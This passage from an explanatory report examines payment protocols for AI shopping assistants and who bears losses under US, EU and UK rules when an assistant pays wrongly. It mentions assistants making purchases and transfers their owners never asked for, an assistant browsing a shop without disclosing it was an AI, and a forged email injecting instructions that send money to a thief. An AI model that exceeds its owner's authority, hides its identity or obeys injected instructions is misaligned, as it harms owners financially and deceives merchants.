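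If the owner is away, the intent mandate needs more detail. Suppose the owner wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $120 each. The owner signs a mandate with the price limit, the timing and any other conditions. When the assistant finds tickets that meet them, it generates the cart mandate itself and pays without showing the owner the cart first.

The protection then depends on how well the owner has written the conditions. If the mandate doesn't say whether the $120 includes fees, the tickets could cost much more, as Operator's eggs did. If it sets a price but no quantity, the assistant could buy too many tickets, just as it could make repeated purchases under a $50 cap with no daily limit. And if the assistant misreads the owner's request when turning it into a mandate, the signature will apply to the mistaken version. The owner still needs to read the mandate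 before signing, so AP2 doesn't remove the problem of people approving things without reading them.

Signed permissions would make it easier to tell afterwards whether the owner had authorised a purchase or the assistant had overreached. Mastercard and Google have developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions the owner has authorised. An investigator could compare that log with the payment without relying on the assistant's explanation.

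AP2 is still at an early, pre-release stage. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, in April 2026. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent at the same time, and a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa was to review and develop both. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* says that Google also published version 0.2 of AP2, which added support for payments made while the owner is absent.

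### Recognising an assistant

A signed permission shows what the owner allowed, but a shop or bank also needs to know which assistant is using it. Visa plans to tie its card tokens for ChatGPT to that assistant, so a different program that obtained a token shouldn't be able to spend with it. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent instead links the agent's actions to a record of what the owner approved. The FIDO Alliance has a second group working on how a service can confirm that an agent is acting for a particular person within set limits. The group's chairs come from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy company CVS Health.

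Identification can also lead a shop to turn an assistant away. Amazon said it blocked Muse because the assistant was using the site without identifying itself as an AI agent or having Amazon's permission, according to Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse AI agent is a big hit*. Amazon could still have refused Muse if it had identified itself. An assistant's maker may therefore have a reason not to identify it, at least until shops agree to accept it. Recognising an assistant also doesn't show that it is behaving well, since a shop could correctly identify Muse and still accept a booking that the assistant's owner never wanted.

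The card networks don't yet share one system. Forkast describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE as competing to become the standard. But in September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their protocols compatible, as McConvey reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

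More proposals followed in the autumn. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warned merchants on 1 October not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably wouldn't be a single winner. Less than a week later, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that Meta, Stripe, Shopify, Walmart and others were developing another open standard. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that by late November, rival AI companies were also working together on agent protocols.

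Until shops widely require signed permissions, an assistant that can't use one at a shop may still be able to pay with an ordinary card. An owner who wants a limit that applies everywhere has to set it on the card or the account.

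## Who bears the loss

When an assistant sends money to the wrong place, the loss may fall on the owner, the bank, the shop or the company that made the assistant. In the United States, who bears it depends mainly on how the assistant got access and whether it paid from a bank account or with a credit card. A bank usually has to cover most of what a thief takes with a stolen password. An owner who gave the password to an assistant will probably have to bear the losses from its mistakes, though no court appears to have decided such a case by late November 2026.

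### The US rule for bank accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised transfers from their personal accounts. The detailed rules are in Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees. Under the bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

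The exception for shared access matters most to owners of assistants. If a customer gives somebody a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them. Under an official comment, the customer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker given access goes beyond what the customer permitted. By the same reasoning, an owner who shares a password to let an assistant pay a $140 electricity bill is liable if the assistant sends $3,000 to a stranger.

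The owner can end the exception by notifying the bank. Deleting the password from the assistant or complaining to its maker doesn't end it. The safest course is to call the bank, name the assistant, say that its transfers are no longer authorised, and note the time of the call. The owner should also change the password, because the bank may not be able to recognise the assistant's logins. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version effective in May, also required that the bank have a reasonable opportunity to act on such a notice, unless the law provided otherwise.

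The exception doesn't cover thieves. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal makes it using a password they tricked the customer into revealing, or stole from another company the customer had given it to. An owner should therefore still be protected if hackers took their bank password from an assistant maker's servers and used it themselves.

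The owner's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report the problem. The limits below come from *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

| When the owner tells the bank | Most the owner can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
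| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | The amount above, plus any transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

Suppose an owner learns on Monday that a thief has the password, but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $3,000 on Thursday, the owner may have to pay $500. If the thief takes it on Tuesday, the owner pays only $50, because the theft happened within the two days allowed for reporting.

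Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even when a customer writes the PIN on the card, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. An owner who leaves a password on a note beside the computer therefore has more protection than one who gives it to an assistant.

The bank has to investigate promptly once the owner reports a problem. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives the usual deadlines as ten business days for a preliminary decision, which can sometimes be extended, and 45 days for a final one. The bank also has to prove that the owner authorised the transfer, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes. An assistant's activity log could help either side, because it might show that the owner never asked for the payment, but also that the owner shared the password.

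Some payments fall outside these rules. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that state law governs wire transfers. An unauthorised wire generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. It is also uncertain how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that assistants looking for lower fees may choose newer payment systems with weaker protection. The owner might then lose the right to a refund.

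### Whether software counts as a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company or a government agency, and doesn't mention software. This seems to help the owner, because the exception applies only when the customer has given access to a "person".

But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the assistant isn't a person, then either the owner or the company running the assistant initiated the transfer, and the owner bears the loss in both cases. If the owner initiated it, using the assistant as a tool, it was the customer's own transfer and so wasn't unauthorised. If the company did, the exception applies after all, because a company is a person and the owner gave it the password. The first reading suits OpenClaw on the owner's own laptop, while the second might suit Muse, which runs on Meta's cloud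 computers.

Lawyers and banks disagree about how clear it is whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. The law firm Goodwin calls the question "largely settled" and says customers are responsible when they give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI". The Consumer Bankers Association considers it open, and asks whether giving an assistant access to an account triggers the exception that shifts the loss to the customer. Its doubts are somewhat more credible because its members would benefit if the exception applied.

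No regulator has settled who bears the loss. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses mistaken transactions as the "errant agent problem" and concludes that current practices seem robust, partly because a purchase beyond the owner's credit limit would fail. But if the owner has $10,000 of unused credit, the limit still allows mistaken purchases up to that amount, and it doesn't determine who pays for them.

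Contract law is more explicit about software. Every state except New York has a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act or a close equivalent, under which computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. If an assistant accepts a two-year phone plan, its owner may therefore have trouble arguing that no contract exists because they never saw it.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Its test for unauthorised use differs from the one for bank accounts. According to the parallel Federal Reserve text in LegalFix's *§ 226.12*, use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit.

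Actual authority is what the owner told the assistant it could do. Implied authority covers steps that reasonably go with the task, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority depends on how things look to an outsider. If an owner's conduct gives a shop good reason to believe that the assistant may buy things, a private instruction not to spend more than $50 may not protect the owner. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an assistant that goes beyond its instructions.

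Regulation Z has no automatic exception for people the owner gave the card to, so the facts matter more. An owner who loaded a card into an assistant's payment wallet would struggle to deny that the assistant had authority to buy. Geoffrey Fowler had a better argument when Operator bought him eggs for $31.43, because he had given it his shop logins only to compare prices. But he received the eggs, which could count as a benefit. In a 2001 Connecticut case that the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a man received $25 a month for letting somebody else use his card account. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorised use, because he had benefited.

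A cardholder can dispute even an authorised purchase if they haven't accepted the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, so an owner who refuses an unwanted delivery may get the money back. In practice the shop bears that loss, and Goodwin warns that some customers may dispute purchases just because they dislike what the assistant chose. A shop that loses many disputes may face penalties from its payment processor or lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the assistant's provider, but small ones have less bargaining power.

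Card companies also offer protection that the law doesn't require. Wells Fargo, for example, promises that customers won't be responsible for unauthorised debit or credit card transactions that they report promptly. This removes a theft victim's remaining $50 of liability, but it doesn't change which transactions count as unauthorised.

Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. This could cover losses that the "zero liability" promises don't, since the owner wouldn't have to show that the assistant lacked authority. An owner should check that it covers their assistant and type of purchase before relying on it. An owner who approves a purchase through Link, Muse's payment wallet, without reading the request will find it harder to claim later that the purchase was unauthorised.

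### One $3,000 loss in four versions

The table shows how these rules apply to a $3,000 loss if the bank transfers were not wires, the money went to a stranger, and the owner got nothing in return.

| What happened | Likely status | Owner pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the password and transferred the money | Unauthorised | $50 if reported in time, up to $500 if later | Bank |
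| The owner gave the assistant the password, and it transferred the money unasked | Probably authorised | $3,000 | Nobody, unless the recipient or the assistant's maker pays it back |
| The same, after the owner had told the bank to stop the assistant's transfers | Probably unauthorised | Nothing | Bank |
| The assistant bought something unasked with the owner's credit card | Depends on its authority | $50 at most if it had none, otherwise up to $3,000 | Card issuer or shop |

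Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says banks wouldn't have to repay a loss caused by an assistant, because the customer chose to hand over access. It leaves out the owner's right to withdraw that access, which takes a single phone call to the bank. After that call, the owner shouldn't bear even the $50 share of a new loss, because that share covers only transfers made before the bank was notified.

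In the third version, a bank might still argue that the assistant was only the owner's tool, so the owner made the transfer. This argument seems weak, since the bank would be relying on instructions that the owner had specifically told it not to accept.

Prompt injection is harder to place in the table. Suppose a forged email leads the assistant to send the $3,000 to a thief. The owner could argue that the thief initiated the transfer through fraud, as in the CFPB's examples of stolen passwords. But this thief never had the password, and the transfer came from an assistant the owner had given access to the account. The Consumer Bankers Association lists payments by a compromised agent as an unresolved question. In November 2026 the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, warned that a successful attack could empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on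 responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

### The banks' new terms

Several banks have rewritten their customer agreements since Muse appeared. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026. The summary in the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The full agreement says that using such tools is "at your own risk", according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

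JPMorgan Chase's new agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reports that, under the agreement, a customer who gives an assistant access authorises everything the assistant does. Chase already tries to block such assistants, so this term would matter mostly for those the bank fails to recognise.

Citi changed its online agreement in November. A spokesperson said that customers who give outside assistants access are "responsible for activities conducted through those agents", according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The article reports similar changes at Citizens and PNC, and says that Citi's customers face no extra liability if they use the bank's own AI tools.

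The idea behind these terms predates AI assistants. A 2026 Citibank credit card agreement makes customers pay for transactions by people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible" for them. Wells Fargo's May agreement did much the same for people customers appoint to manage their accounts. The new terms extend this principle to software. This makes the contract less uncertain about the word "person", but the legal uncertainty remains.

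A bank's terms can't take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because the Act prohibits agreements that waive them. The CFPB considers any contract that tries to do so a violation. If an assistant misuses a password its owner gave it, the terms may only restate the Act's existing exception. They would probably have no effect on transfers made after the owner withdrew permission, or by a thief who stole the password from the assistant's maker. TechRadar reports that the terms also make customers responsible if somebody hacks the assistant. Whether that is lawful depends on how courts classify prompt injection.

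Shops are making similar changes. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target now treats purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer. This may strengthen Target's position in a dispute over a card payment, but it doesn't bind the card issuer.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same model. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and can make the customer bear at most €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK.

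Carelessness matters more in Europe than in the United States. A European customer who has been grossly negligent with a password can lose the whole amount, and a bank might well argue that giving the password to an assistant was grossly negligent. If that argument succeeded, a European owner would be no better off than an American one.

The owner could be better off if the assistant uses a licensed payment service instead of the owner's password. Under both sets of rules, companies can get a licence to initiate payments from customers' bank accounts. If a customer didn't authorise such a payment, the bank refunds it first, so the owner would not have to sue anyone. The bank can then recover the money from the licensed company if that company was at fault. There could still be a dispute over whether a broad instruction such as "pay my bills" amounted to consent to a particular payment.

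PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which usually means two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* points out that this requirement can stop an assistant from completing a payment. That is inconvenient for an owner who wants the assistant to shop overnight, but it would have stopped some of the unwanted purchases described earlier.

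These rules predate personal assistants, and newer AI law doesn't cover what they leave out. According to Chargeflow, the EU's AI Act doesn't list shopping agents among its high-risk uses, though it already requires disclosure that a system is AI. In the UK, the Treasury has opened a consultation on payments by AI agents.

### Claims against the assistant's maker

An owner who can't get the money back from the bank may try to recover it from the company that made the assistant. Goodwin regards the company's liability as the real unresolved question. American payment laws don't cover it, so courts would have to apply general principles case by case, looking at what the owner asked for, how the assistant interpreted the request and what records exist.

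Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a ticket has to be usable, and that no reasonable person needs to say so. The maker could reply that its assistant did exactly what the user asked. The case would be easier to judge if the assistant had bought a ticket to the wrong city.

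The owner could base a claim on several areas of law, including agency law. Human agents, such as estate agents, owe their clients duties of loyalty and care, and generally can't take money from the other side without the client's consent. If those duties applied to AI assistants, a maker that earned a commission on purchases might have to disclose it and get the owner's agreement. But the standard definition of an agent in American law assumes that the agent is a person who can agree to take on the role, and the Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether software can qualify.

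An owner could also sue under product liability law, since manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent. But the owner would have to show that the assistant was defective and not just wrong once, and this area of law developed mainly around physical injuries and damaged property. Owners could sue for breach of contract too, but makers write their own terms of service and few customers read them. Most online services also use arbitration clauses, which limit customers' ability to sue together. Participants at a 2025 symposium held by the association doubted that many people would pursue small claims. Legal fees could easily exceed a $3,000 loss.

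Makers that offer their own payment tools may have more obligations. Under Regulation E, a "financial institution" can be any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB gives the example of a mobile wallet that lets a customer pay from an account at an outside bank. A company whose assistant has a similar wallet might therefore have to investigate errors as a bank does, though no regulator seems to have applied the definition to such a company.

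Card networks have also begun to set rules. Visa requires companies that provide payments by AI agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Goodwin notes that following these rules protects a company from Visa's penalties but not from its customers' claims. The required records may also give owners the evidence they need for those claims.

Lawyers expect the courts to face these questions soon, according to Jon Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Law360, 2 November 2026). Officials have said little that would help a court. At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. She declined to take a position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more direct in September, telling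 a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate", as FedScoop reports. However, he was opposing special exemptions for AI companies in general and did not propose a rule for payments.

### Who should pay

The case for leaving the loss with owners is that they chose the assistant, decided what it could access and know what it was supposed to do. Owners who face no loss have less reason to use a separate account or a daily cap. But owners can't inspect the model or test it on every kind of request, and the loss could be ruinous. Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association told American Banker that people could lose all their funds and not know how to get relief.

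Banks can absorb a $3,000 loss more easily than most households, and they already have staff who investigate disputed payments. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 Act with giving customers the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The same protection might encourage people to use assistants. But a bank can't see what the owner asked the assistant to do. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks could end up paying for the mistakes of AI agents they don't control. If the law made banks pay, they would have a strong reason to block every assistant they could detect.

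The maker is the only party that can correct the model, and it usually has the best record of what went wrong. If it had to pay for errors such as invented account numbers and repeated payments, it would have a reason to prevent them. It could spread the cost across all its customers through the subscription price. The case for making it pay is weaker when the request was vague, as with the owner who would have been glad to see $900 move from savings to the credit card. It fails for open-source software such as OpenClaw, where the owner chooses the safeguards and there may be no company to pay.

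Dividing losses by cause would probably be fairer than assigning them all to one party. The maker could pay when the assistant departed from a clear instruction, the bank when it ignored a notice or a limit it had agreed to enforce, and the owner when the assistant did what it was told. But someone would have to establish the cause each time, and for a purchase as small as Fowler's eggs, the investigation would cost far more than the refund.
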